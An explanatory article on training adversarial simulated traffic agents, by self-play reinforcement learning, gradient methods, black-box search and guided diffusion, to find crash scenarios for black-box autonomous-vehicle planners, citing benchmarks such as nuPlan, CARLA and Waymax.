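# Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Adversarial Traffic Agents Against Black-Box Autonomous Vehicle Planners

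## What are planners, traffic agents and black boxes in driving simulation?

A planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides where the car goes next. An adversarial traffic agent is a simulated road user, usually another car, that tries to make the planner fail. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward, is one way to produce such agents. Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning in which learners practise against copies or earlier versions of themselves.

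Developers test planners in simulation because the failures they most need to find are rare on real roads and dangerous to stage. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata et al., 2024) gives the example of an emergency stop for a child who runs into the street, which nobody can ethically arrange for a recording. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) calls the search for such cases falsification. The tester looks for a disturbance in the surroundings that makes the system break a stated safety rule. Estimating how often the system will fail is a separate task that also requires a model of how likely each disturbance is. A crash found by an adversary therefore shows that the system can fail but not how many failures to expect per kilometre.

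### The planner and the simulation loop

Most self-driving software works in stages. Perception turns camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data into a list of objects, prediction estimates where those objects will go, and the planner chooses a path. In a simulation, the car the planner drives is called the ego vehicle. Every other moving road user is called a traffic agent, whether a script, a recording or a learned policy controls it.

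In the widely used benchmark nuPlan, the planner receives a detailed map, the tracks of the surrounding road users and the state of the traffic lights. It returns a trajectory, a series of future positions and headings at fixed times. A controller then turns that trajectory into motion. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which one component steers the car along the planned path and a simple model of the car's movement calculates where it ends up. The controller also stops entrants from submitting paths that no real car could follow.

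Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe one step of the simulation loop in *nuPlan-R*. The planner reads the map and everyone's recent movements, and the controller moves the ego vehicle accordingly. A second model reads the same information and moves the other cars. The new positions become the next observation, and the cycle repeats ten times a second. Because the planner and the second model both act on the same past observations, another car cannot react to a swerve by the ego vehicle until the next step.

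In closed-loop simulation, the planner's actions change what happens next. In an open-loop test, the ego vehicle follows a recorded human drive whatever the planner proposes, so the test cannot show a small error growing into a crash. The tester instead measures how far the proposal strays from the human driver's path.

A closed-loop simulation must also determine how the vehicles around the ego vehicle behave. The simplest option is to replay their recorded movements, but a replayed car does not brake for an ego vehicle that has left its own recorded path, and may drive straight into it. The common alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that follows the lane and adjusts speed to the car in front. This model also has flaws. Hallgarten and colleagues collected 51 ordinary nuPlan scenes in which a strong planner, PDM-Closed, scored badly. In 28 of them, the test itself was at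 fault. Twenty had simulation faults, such as a start position off the road or an object that appeared from nowhere, and in the other eight the scripted cars drove in unrealistically unsafe ways, such as running a red light.

### Positions or camera images

Driving simulators differ in how much of the world they model. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), built at Waymo and Google DeepMind, tracks the position, heading, speed and size of each road user, the colours of the traffic lights, and the road and lane boundaries. Its developers left out cameras and lidar because they regard driving policy as mainly a problem of behaviour. A collision in such a simulator is simply an overlap between two road users' rectangles, seen from above. Simulators of this kind also run much faster than those that simulate sensors, which matters for a method that learns from enormous numbers of attempts.

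The CARLA simulator (Dosovitskiy et al., 2017) draws a street with a video-game engine and sends camera images to the driving program, which sends back steering, throttle and brake commands. It can therefore test end-to-end systems, which go from sensor data to driving without separate stages. CARLA also reports the exact position of every moving object, so researchers who care only about planning can ignore the images.

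Simulating sensors is useful because some crashes begin with errors in perception, before the planner acts. *AdvSim*, by Wang, Pun and colleagues, altered the paths of cars in recorded scenes and recomputed the lidar data to match, including the areas that the moved vehicles now hid. On the altered scenes, the average precision of one driving system's object detector dropped from 81.7 to 72.7 per cent. A simulator that gives the planner perfect positions would have missed this drop. Recorded streets are also becoming easier to turn into images. NVIDIA's *Instant NuRec* (2026) reconstructs a 10–20-second scene from several cameras in roughly 1.5 seconds.

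Four datasets and simulators recur in the research on adversarial traffic:

- nuPlan combines 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore with a closed-loop simulator. Its score rewards progress, comfort, legal speed and a safe time gap, and an at-fault crash cuts a scene's score to half or to nothing.
- InterPlan is the work of Hallgarten and colleagues, who rebuilt nuPlan scenes into 80 rare ones with roadworks, accident sites, jaywalkers and forced lane changes. PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 on ordinary scenes and 42 here. *G2DP* (2026), a paper on a newer planner, used 335 InterPlan scenes, so scores from different years may not compare.
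- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, introduced, holds more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds from six US cities, chosen because road users interact in them. It is a forecasting dataset, and Waymax turns its scenes into simulations.
- CARLA is open-source, and its towns are the work of digital artists, with scripted traffic in place of recorded drivers.

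### Reinforcement learning in one cut-in

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa et al., 2026) simulates two cars on a two-lane highway. One, the ego vehicle, tries to drive fast without crashing. The other, the adversary, might learn to move into the ego vehicle's lane just ahead of it and then slow down.

The adversary's state, meaning what it observes, consists of eight numbers: the position and velocity of both cars, along and across the road. Its five possible actions are to change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. Its policy is the rule that picks an action for each state, and training changes that rule. A rollout is one run of the scene, which here lasts at most 40 steps, and fewer if the cars collide. An agent step is one decision by one road user, and researchers measure the amount of training in agent steps.

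The reward is the number that training tries to maximize. Many adversaries receive a reward of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, which gives an untrained adversary little to learn from because most early rollouts end without a crash. Humeniuk and colleagues add a smaller reward at each step for coming closer than a safe following distance, which they compute from the two speeds, a braking limit of 5 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a 5-metre margin. If the ego vehicle travels at 30 metres per second and the adversary pulls in ahead of it at 25, the safe distance is 38.5 metres. At a gap of 20 metres, the adversary receives about 0.48 for that step.

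The adversary receives the large reward at the end, 30 for a crash if it kept the safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. If it cut in at 20 metres and the cars then collided, it receives a penalty of 3.7, proportional to how far it fell short of the safe distance. The reward therefore determines what kind of adversary training produces, and a designer who rewards every crash equally can expect a reckless one.

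The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It collects a batch of rollouts, then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes how the method removes the incentive to move any action's probability far from its old value in one update, which limits the damage from a misleading batch. PPO is a policy-gradient method that learns from sampled actions and rewards, so it doesn't need a derivative of the planner or the simulator. Other algorithms sometimes work better. Humeniuk and colleagues got consistently better results from deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action and takes the best.

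### Frozen planners and self-play

In the highway example, the ego vehicle's planner is frozen, meaning it stays the same while the adversary learns. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the frozen planner as part of the adversary's environment. Like road friction, the planner helps determine what happens after each action the adversary takes. This gives the adversary an ordinary single-learner problem with fixed rules. It learns to beat this particular planner, and a crash it causes is direct evidence about that planner.

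In self-play, a policy trains in scenes where copies or past versions of itself drive the other cars, so its surroundings change as it improves. In asymmetric self-play, a teacher sets problems that it can solve itself, and a student must learn to solve them. Neither method requires the planner under test during training. After training, researchers can run the agents against it for the first time without adapting them further, which they call zero-shot transfer.

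Both kinds of training are called adversarial self-play, so the label can mislead. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, call their method self-play fine-tuning. They start from a planner and a learned traffic model that share an architecture and a vocabulary of movements. They first freeze a reference version of the planner and train the traffic model to attack it, then freeze the attackers and train the planner to cope with them. They freeze one side at a time because updating two large models against each other at once is notoriously unstable. Under the distinction drawn here, this is frozen-opponent training done once in each direction. It also requires retraining the planner, which an outside tester can seldom do.

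### Three levels of access

How an adversary can be trained depends on the tester's access to the planner. With no access during training, the tester must build the adversary against a substitute and hope that it transfers. Wang and colleagues measured this transfer for altered scenes. Scenes built against a simple imitation-learning system did not transfer to a stronger system, P3, which collided in 6.8 per cent of them, compared with 8.5 per cent of the original scenes. Scenes built against P3 did transfer, raising the imitation learner's collision rate from 20.4 to 26.4 per cent and another system's from 12.1 to 22.2 per cent. These adversaries followed paths fixed in advance, in an open-loop test, so agents that react to the planner may transfer better or worse.

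With query access, the tester can run the planner and observe its behavior as often as time allows, but can't see its code, weights or gradients. The rest of this subject uses "black box" in this sense. A small search can require few queries. Wang and colleagues needed 75 per scene with an efficient search method and 1,600 with a genetic algorithm, a slower trial-and-error search. A closed-loop rollout uses more because it queries the planner at every step.

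A tester may be limited to querying a planner for several reasons. A carmaker that buys driving software from a supplier, or an outside assessor, may receive a program it can run but no source code. With hand-written rules, the tester may be able to read every line and still have no useful gradient, because a rule such as "stop if the gap is under ten metres" jumps from one answer to another. Rule-based planners can outperform learned ones. In the 2024 comparison by Hallgarten and colleagues, the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 92 on ordinary nuPlan scenes, while the best purely learned planner scored 75. Corso and colleagues also count a system as a black box if it is too complex to reason about explicitly, even when its design is open to inspection.

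With full, or white-box, access, the tester has the planner's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the planner's input would change the path it returns. Developers usually have this access to their own neural planners. An attack that uses these gradients also needs gradients through the simulator, because the adversary's steering affects the outcome through the simulator as well as the planner. Fu and colleagues wrote the Waymax simulator so that derivatives can pass through each simulated step.

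## Why can a crash not simply be differentiated?

Neural networks usually learn from derivatives, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the error. Training uses them to adjust the parameters so that the error shrinks. An adversary could learn the same way if a computer could calculate how a small change in the adversary's parameters changes the outcome of a scene. But a failure reward is 1 when the planner crashes and 0 otherwise, so it gives no useful derivative, even in a simulator such as Waymax that passes derivatives through each step.

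### Where the gradient breaks

The adversary's parameters, θ, determine how its car steers and accelerates, and so where it goes. The planner responds at the next step, and the loop continues until the rollout ends, when the simulator checks whether the two cars overlapped and assigns the reward. By the chain rule, the derivative of the reward with respect to θ is a sum of products, with one factor for each link on a path from θ to the reward. If a link's derivative is zero or does not exist, no product containing it can contribute to the sum.

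The overlap check is such a link. If the adversary misses the ego vehicle by half a metre, it would still miss after steering one centimetre closer, so the reward stays at 0 and its derivative is 0. If the cars collide, a centimetre either way usually leaves them in collision, and the derivative is 0 again. The reward jumps only at the exact point of contact, where it has no derivative. An optimiser that follows derivatives therefore learns nothing from either outcome.

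Randomness makes the average outcome smooth, but it does not fix the sampled derivatives. Suppose the adversary's final position scatters around its aim with a standard deviation of one metre. Its chance of closing the half-metre gap is then about 31 per cent, and aiming slightly closer raises that chance at a rate of about 35 percentage points per metre. Yet every sampled run still has a derivative of 0, so their average is also 0. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, work through this case with a step function and point out that, because all the samples agree, the wrong answer appears to have no statistical error.

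Discrete choices inside planners and simulators break the chain of derivatives in a similar way. Rempe, Philion and colleagues, in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, built a rule-based planner that generates candidate paths along the lanes and picks the one that covers the most distance with a low probability of collision. A small shift in the adversary's position usually doesn't change the choice, but at some threshold the planner switches to a different path. The way a simulator stores positions can also break the chain. *Ultra-fast Traffic Nowcasting and Control via Differentiable Agent-based Simulation* (2026) describes how a simulated car's stored position jumps when it moves from one road link to the next, which cuts the derivatives between the two links.

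A black-box planner breaks the chain of derivatives because it does not output the rate at which its path changes with the scene. A tester can estimate that rate by nudging each input in turn and rerunning the planner. Rempe and colleagues found that this was about 40 times slower than their own method and took several hours for a single scene.

### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods instead differentiate the probability of the adversary's own actions. This requires a policy that is partly random. After observing o, the adversary takes action a with probability π(a|o). The designer chose the network that computes these probabilities, so their derivatives with respect to θ are always available.

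Let τ stand for one complete rollout, R(τ) for its reward, and P(τ) for its probability. The adversary's objective J is the average reward:

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) · R(τ), summed over all possible rollouts.

Changing θ does not change the reward of a given rollout. It changes only how often that rollout occurs. So the gradient, written ∇, acts on P alone:

∇J = Σ ∇P(τ) · R(τ).

This sum runs over every possible rollout, which nobody can enumerate. An identity from calculus, ∇P = P · ∇ log P, turns it into an average over rollouts that the tester can sample:

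∇J = Σ P(τ) · R(τ) · ∇ log P(τ) = E[R · ∇ log P(τ)].

The probability of a rollout is a product. It contains the probability of the starting scene and then, for each step, the probability of the adversary's action and the probability of the next scene given everything so far. The planner and the simulator together determine that last factor. A logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log P(τ) = log P(start) + Σ log π(a|o) + Σ log P(next scene | history, action).

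The starting scene does not depend on θ. Neither does the last sum, because once the history and the adversary's action are fixed, the planner and the simulator respond in the same way whatever parameters produced that action. Both terms have a gradient of zero and drop out, which leaves

∇J = E[R · Σ ∇ log π(a|o)].

The planner still affects the result because it helps determine which rollouts end in a crash, and therefore R. But the formula doesn't require derivatives of the planner, the simulator or the reward. To use it, the tester runs a batch of rollouts, multiplies each reward by the summed gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions taken, and averages the products. Updating the policy along this average makes actions that preceded crashes more probable.

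Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, point out that the proof does not require the next scene to depend only on the current one, so it still applies when the planner has a memory or follows a hidden intention. Suh and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the estimate remains correct on average when the reward and the motion contain jumps. In self-play, if a copy of the adversary drives the other car, the copy's actions also depend on θ, and the terms cancel only if training treats the copy as fixed.

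### How many rollouts one gradient takes

An estimate that is correct on average can still be unreliable when most samples contain no crash. Suppose an adversary makes one decision per rollout. It cuts in with probability p = 0.05, and 20 per cent of cut-ins cause a crash. The policy network outputs a logit, which can be any real number, and a standard formula converts it into p.

The average reward is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so one rollout in 100 ends in a crash. The gradient of log p with respect to the logit is 1 − p, or 0.95. A rollout with a crash therefore contributes 1 × 0.95, and the other 99 contribute nothing because their reward is 0. The average is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, which equals the true gradient, p(1 − p) × 0.2.

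If the gradient estimate from a single rollout is 0.95 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is about 0.094, ten times its mean. Averaging N rollouts divides the standard deviation by the square root of N. To reduce the error to 0.00095, a tenth of the gradient, the tester needs about 9,900 rollouts for one update to a policy with one parameter and one decision. Training can make progress with much rougher estimates, but a batch of 100 rollouts contains no crash 37 per cent of the time, and its estimate is then exactly zero.

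The number of rollouts needed depends almost entirely on how often crashes occur. The same accuracy takes 900 rollouts at a crash rate of 10 per cent and 99,900 at a rate of 0.1 per cent. An adversary therefore learns faster once it starts to succeed, but it may hardly begin to learn against a very good planner. If p were 0, the adversary would never cut in and so never find out that cutting in works.

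Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe the general form of this problem. If only a fraction p of the data carries information about the gradient, an estimate that averages over all the data has at least 1/p times the variance of an estimate from the informative data alone. This result relies on an independence assumption that they consider reasonable early in training. For one-in-a-million events, the variance is at least a million times larger. They were considering a planner learning to avoid crashes, but the arithmetic applies equally to an adversary learning to cause them.

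Longer rollouts add further noise, since a crash at the end gives credit to every action before it, including irrelevant ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that a merge takes about 250 decisions at ten per second. They reduced the effective number roughly tenfold by learning high-level choices, such as whether to change lane, that are made less often than the detailed ones. The designer of an adversary can use the same method.

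### Baselines and shaped rewards

A baseline is a number that the training algorithm subtracts from the reward before multiplying. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action it is compared with or on anything that happens afterwards. In the cut-in example, subtracting the average reward of 0.01 gives crash-free rollouts a small weight, so one in which the adversary stayed in its lane now counts slightly in favour of cutting in. This reduces the number of rollouts needed only slightly, from 9,900 to about 9,700. The best constant baseline, 0.19, reduces it to 8,000.

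Most of the remaining noise comes from the crash itself, because a cut-in succeeds only one time in five and a baseline cannot predict which time. If the algorithm knew the long-run value of a cut-in, 0.2, and used it in place of the actual outcome, every rollout would give the exact gradient. With the baseline of 0.19, a rollout with a cut-in would contribute (0.2 − 0.19) × 0.95 = 0.0095, and one without would contribute (0 − 0.19) × (−0.05), also 0.0095. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate such values, but the critic has to learn the 0.2 from the same rare crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same objection to baselines in general, arguing that the noise moves into the estimate of the baseline. They add that if accidents occur with probability p, a learner needs on average 1/p rollouts to see one.

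A shaped reward rewards progress towards a crash as well as the crash itself. If the designer in the example gave 0.2 for every cut-in instead of rewarding the crash, the average reward and the gradient would stay the same, but one rollout in 20 would earn a reward instead of one in 100, and the number of rollouts required would fall to 1,900. In practice nobody knows the 0.2 in advance, so designers reward something they can measure, such as the short following gap in the highway example.

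Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Non-differentiable Reward Optimization for Diffusion-based Autonomous Motion Planning*, instead loosen the definition of a collision. Their reward depends on whether two agents come within a threshold distance of each other, and before each update they adjust the threshold until roughly half the batch earns a reward. They were training a planner to avoid pedestrians, but the same adjustment could be used to train an adversary that causes too few crashes. On one dataset their planner's collision rate fell from 6.3 to 1.5 per cent, while steering the original planner with the gradient of a smooth collision cost reduced it only to 5.6 per cent. The test also rewarded reaching the goal, so the threshold alone does not explain the gap.

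Shaping changes what the adversary learns to do, and the change can be harmful. For example, a designer might give a reward of 0.5 for every step spent within ten metres of the ego vehicle and 10 for a crash, in a rollout of 40 steps. An adversary that closes in and crashes after ten steps earns 15, but one that tails the ego vehicle to the end without touching it earns 20, so training favours tailing. Rewarding each metre by which the gap shrinks and penalising each metre by which it grows removes that incentive, because keeping a constant distance then earns nothing.

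Distance can also be a poor guide to danger, because a car can pass very close to another without being on course to hit it. Wang and colleagues compared objectives for altering the paths of recorded cars. Minimising the closest distance to the ego vehicle led to collisions in 13.5 per cent of scenes, against 8.5 per cent for the unaltered scenes. Their own combination of cost functions led to collisions in 32.0 per cent.

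Time to collision accounts for speed but has a different flaw. Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, found that an adversary steered by it tends to head for the ego vehicle's current position, often causing an abrupt crash that the planner has no chance to avoid. They aimed the adversary instead at the position the ego vehicle would reach a little later, which produced more gradual interceptions.

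### Smoothing the crash

A failure reward does not necessarily require reinforcement learning, because a tester can also repair the broken chain by replacing each jump with a smooth curve, a technique known as differentiable relaxation. For a crash, the simplest substitute is an S-shaped function of the gap between the cars, close to 1 when they overlap and close to 0 when they are far apart. A temperature setting controls how gradual the curve is. A teacher–student system from the self-driving company Waabi also relaxes its crash reward.

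Choosing the temperature involves a compromise. At a temperature of one metre, a miss by half a metre counts as 0.38 of a crash, and the slope of 0.24 per metre gives the optimiser a clear direction, but the adversary earns a good part of the reward for near misses. At one centimetre, the same miss correctly counts for practically nothing, but the slope is only about 10⁻²⁰ per metre, which is too small to guide the optimiser even though the curve is still smooth.

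Suh and colleagues call the resulting error empirical bias. They illustrate it with a random quantity that is almost always 0 but occasionally enormous, so that its true average is 1. If the large value turns up once in a thousand draws, a batch of 100 misses it about nine times in ten, and the batch average is then 0 with no spread. A steep function substituted for a crash behaves the same way, because the few samples that land on the steep part hold nearly all the gradient.

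Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, combined the direct derivative with the policy gradient, giving more weight at each time step to whichever was less noisy. This did well on standard robot-control tasks without any special test for jumps, and they concluded that bias from jumps played little part there. But on deliberately discontinuous test problems, a check that switched to the policy gradient near a jump helped. Neither paper studies traffic. A plain failure reward looks more like the discontinuous problems, since all of its value is on one side of a jump.

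Relaxation can extend beyond the reward to the simulator. *Differentiable Agent-Based Simulation for Gradient-Guided Simulation-Based Optimization* (Andelfinger, 2021) replaced the if-then branches of traffic models with smooth approximations. Gradient-based methods then did far better than gradient-free ones at timing many traffic signals at once. The 2026 traffic simulator with the jumping positions needs more elaborate repairs. To model a driver's choice of road, it blends the options instead of picking one, and it uses a device that makes a hard choice when the simulation runs forward but uses a smooth derivative when the gradient runs back. These repairs require rewriting the code, which an outside tester cannot do with a black-box planner.

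### Gradients that leave the planner out

Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, asked whether the whole chain has to be differentiable. Their method starts from an ordinary scene in the CARLA simulator and adjusts the steering and acceleration of one to four cars until one of them collides with the ego vehicle. The planner drives the ego vehicle in every iteration and reacts to the other cars, but the gradient calculation holds its responses constant. The gradient runs only through a bicycle model, a simple formula for how a car moves when it steers and accelerates.

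Each iteration therefore computes only how the adversary should have steered to come closer to the ego vehicle, given the path the ego vehicle just drove. The next iteration runs the planner again with the new steering and corrects the steering based on the planner's response. The method reduces a cost that has no crash indicator and consists of the average distance between the ego vehicle and the nearest adversary, plus penalties for leaving the road and for adversaries that approach each other.

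Hanselmann and colleagues tested this on 80 routes at three traffic densities, with up to three minutes on one graphics card for each scene. The method caused a valid collision in 82.5 per cent of scenes, compared with 68.3 per cent for the best black-box search, an evolutionary algorithm, and 66.7 per cent for plain random search. One of their planners was a neural network that read a differentiable map image, so they could also compute the full gradient, including the planner's part. The full gradient did worse, at 75.8 per cent, because each iteration took 3.3 seconds instead of 1.9 and fewer fitted into the time limit. They suspect that the planner's part will matter more once planners are harder to make crash.

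This weakens the case for reinforcement learning considerably. The method also worked against a planner that used CARLA's camera and lidar images, which provide no derivatives, and it caused collisions in at least 80 per cent of scenes with four adversaries. Gradient-based attacks can therefore work against a black-box planner, provided the tester controls the adversary's own motion model.

Rempe and colleagues avoid differentiating the planner by using a learned traffic model to stand in for it. They first train the model on recorded scenes of human traffic, so that a short list of numbers encodes how each car will move and small changes to the numbers give slightly different but still plausible paths. They then search over these lists, one of which represents the planner, using gradients that run only through the traffic model. At each iteration, the real planner drives through the scene,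 and the search adjusts the stand-in to match the path it took and moves the other cars towards a collision with the stand-in.

The stand-in matched the rule-based planner fairly closely. At the end of the search, it was on average 1.23 metres from where the planner actually went. The planner collided in 27.4 per cent of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2 per cent of the originals. The search took six to seven minutes for a scene with ten cars. The collision rate is much lower than in the CARLA experiment, but the two are hard to compare because the planners and roads differ, and because Rempe and colleagues accept fewer crashes in return for traffic that resembles human driving. Their search altered all the cars together, and nobody chose the attacker beforehand.

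### Searching without gradients

Black-box search does not use derivatives. The tester describes an adversary's path with a few numbers, runs the planner, scores the result and tries again. Wang and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of the score from the runs so far and uses it to choose the next one. With 75 queries per scene and a single altered car, it produced collisions in 28.5 per cent of scenes, compared with 19.1 per cent for a method that estimated gradients from 400 queries. They attribute the difference to a score that changes abruptly and to a search space small enough to search without gradients.

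This kind of search gets harder as the search space grows. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the share of scenes that ended in a collision fell from 32.0 per cent with one altered car to 26.9 per cent with five. In the CARLA experiment, the evolutionary search's collision rate fell from 75.0 per cent with two adversaries to 62.5 per cent with four, although more cars should offer more ways to crash. Hanselmann and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of keeping four cars on the road and out of each other's way.

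Falsification tools use a similar loop but search over the settings of a hand-written scenario template. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) directly compares one such method, cross-entropy, with reinforcement learning. Cross-entropy draws settings at random, keeps those that came closest to a failure, and draws the next batch from around them. In the comparison, an adversary drove ahead of several cars under adaptive cruise control and had to make them crash into each other while staying safe itself.

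In 1,000 single-lane simulations, sampling found about 528 failures and the learned adversary about 104. On a multi-lane road, the learned adversary found more failures, 155 to 118, and its crashes scored higher for risk. But each of its simulations took 7.2 seconds, compared with 2.2 for sampling, so it found about 77 failures per hour of simulation while sampling found about 193. Reinforcement learning's advantage there is that it needed no template for the attack, so it can find manoeuvres that the template's author did not think of.

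### Guided diffusion

A diffusion model generates a path by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. During those steps, a tester can steer the path towards a goal by following the gradient of a score, without retraining the model. In a September 2026 study, Pal and colleagues used this method to control one hostile car with a model trained on nuPlan. For a cut-in, the score is the car's squared distance from the centre of the ego vehicle's lane. For sudden braking, the score penalises progress beyond a target that shrinks as the car slows. Both scores are smooth functions of the hostile car's position, so the method doesn't need a crash indicator, and it needs nothing from the planner except its movements.

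The model produces a new path at every step of the simulation, so the hostile car reacts to the ego vehicle, unlike the cars in the path-search methods. Pal and colleagues tested two learned planners on 25 scenes that combined a cut-in with braking. The share of scenes with an at-fault collision by the planner rose from 4 per cent for both planners to 23 per cent for one and 26 per cent for the other. The planner with the higher ordinary score fell further, from 84.7 to 54.0, while the other fell from 80.5 to 67.3.

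The researchers picked only 25 scenes, choosing each scene and its hostile car by hand, and they acknowledge that some selection bias may remain. The results show that the attack works where the layout suits it, but they give little evidence of how often the layout does. The designer also has to name the manoeuvre in advance, so guided diffusion is useful for testing how a planner handles cut-ins, for example, but less useful for finding which manoeuvre it handles worst.

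### When a reactive policy is worth training

A tester has little reason to train a policy for a few scenes and a planner that will not change. Random or Bayesian search is simple and finds many failures when each attack involves one or two cars and can be described by a few numbers. With more cars, using gradients through the bicycle model finds more failures than search does. A learned traffic model takes minutes longer but is justified when the crash has to resemble real traffic. A scenario template is fastest when engineers already know what kind of crash they are looking for.

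Most of these methods produce a fixed adversary path, found by defeating one version of one planner, and that path may no longer cause a crash if the planner changes. Hanselmann and colleagues set aside attack scenes in which their planner always crashed, then trained the planner further on ordinary driving data without attacks. Its crash rate on those scenes fell from 100 to 57 per cent. They explain that a fixed attack can fail just because the planner has adopted a different driving style, even if it is no better at avoiding collisions.

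A policy, by contrast, can respond if the ego vehicle brakes earlier than before, by slowing the adversary too. It needs a long training run, which a search does not, but after that it needs only one rollout, or a few, for each new scene. At six and a half minutes a scene, searching 1,000 scenes takes about 108 hours of computing, and the search has to be repeated for each new version of the planner.

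Two recent systems rely on this reuse. *WorldOcc* (2026) trains one driving policy with PPO on a single consumer graphics card, with a reward of 20 for a collision and a penalty of 10 for leaving the road. The policy controls one car in each training rollout, chosen anew each time, and after training it drives every car the tester selects. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) keeps its adversary fixed and replaces the planner. Its main score, which measures how often a fault model attributes responsibility to the planner under test, was 87.8 per cent with one replacement planner and 86.0 per cent with another of a different design.

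Tests on two replacement planners are weak evidence that a policy will work against any planner. The same adversary was also tested without retraining on two other traffic datasets, and its score was lower on the one recorded at roundabouts. Reuse therefore needs checking against each new planner and road type, which takes some rollouts but no new training.

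## How is an adversary trained against a planner that does not change?

A reactive adversary that a tester can reuse has to be trained. The simplest way to train one is to freeze the planner, so that only the adversary learns.

### The planner becomes part of the environment

When two drivers both learn, the best action for each depends on what the other has learned so far. Freezing the planner removes that dependence. Let s be the current scene, a the adversary's action and b the planner's action. The simulator determines the probability of the next scene s′ given all three, P(s′ | s, a, b), and the planner picks b with probability μ(b | s). For the adversary, the chance of reaching s′ after action a is then

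P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ μ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the planner's possible actions b.

As long as μ stays the same, so does P′, and the adversary has an ordinary single-learner reinforcement learning problem. Sharif and Marijan (2021) use this in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, where they fix the weights of the cars under test and treat a two-player game as a one-player problem. If the planner has a memory, s has to include the recent history as well as the current positions.

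Because the planner does not change, the adversary can learn from old rollouts. Some algorithms, such as deep Q-learning, store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them many times. A step recorded early in the run still shows correctly how the planner responds, which would not be true if the planner were also learning. But in a fully observed problem with a fixed planner, there is always a best policy that takes the same action whenever it meets the same scene, so training does not push an adversary that has found one reliable crash to look for another.

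### One pass through the loop

Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train an adversary on a simulated four-lane highway. Their planner is itself a policy that PPO trained in traffic driven by the Intelligent Driver Model. They then freeze it and put a learning adversary in place of the scripted traffic. Training repeats the following steps:

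1. The tester chooses a starting scene and decides which cars the adversary drives. Here a rollout lasts about 40 seconds.
2. The simulator runs the scene. At each step the adversary receives a small table with the positions and velocities of five nearby vehicles, and it changes lane left or right, speeds up, slows down or carries on. The planner reacts as it would to any other car.
3. The tester scores the outcome. The adversary earns 1 if only the ego vehicle crashes, 0.5 if both cars crash, −1 if only the adversary crashes, and 0 otherwise.
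4. The learning algorithm updates the adversary, and the loop starts again with the planner unchanged.

Once the reward stops rising, the tester freezes the adversary as well and measures it on fresh rollouts.

Step 4 uses TD3, which shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated value under its critic. This requires differentiating the critic, a network that the tester built, but not the planner, so the planner can remain a black box. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of actions.

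The reward in step 3 can favour ramming the ego vehicle over making it crash alone. An adversary that can always ram the ego vehicle earns 0.5 every time. A subtler manoeuvre that makes the ego vehicle crash alone earns 1 when it works and 0 when nothing happens, so it earns more on average only if it works more than half the time, which is unlikely against a competent planner. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the ego vehicle's average reward fell, but they give no crash rates. That reward also depends on speed and on keeping to the right-hand lane, so it would fall even if the planner merely slowed down behind the adversary. The result is therefore weak evidence that the adversary found real faults.

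A tester can also measure how hard a planner is to hit by how long an adversary takes to learn to hit it. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained the same adversary separately against two drivers in a racing simulator. It needed about 470 episodes to learn to hit a driver based on model-predictive control, which plans by optimising over a model of the car, and about 890 to learn to hit one trained by reinforcement learning. Once trained, the adversary took 22 seconds to cause a collision with the first driver and 51 seconds with the second. Both results suggest that the second driver is harder to hit. But learning time also depends on the adversary's algorithm and settings, so the comparison is valid only if those stay the same.

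### Adaptive stress testing and likely failures

Training an adversary against a fixed safety system became an established practice in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method used on prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to warn pilots of impending mid-air collisions. The researchers searched simulated encounters of two and three aircraft for near collisions and passed the results to the developers.

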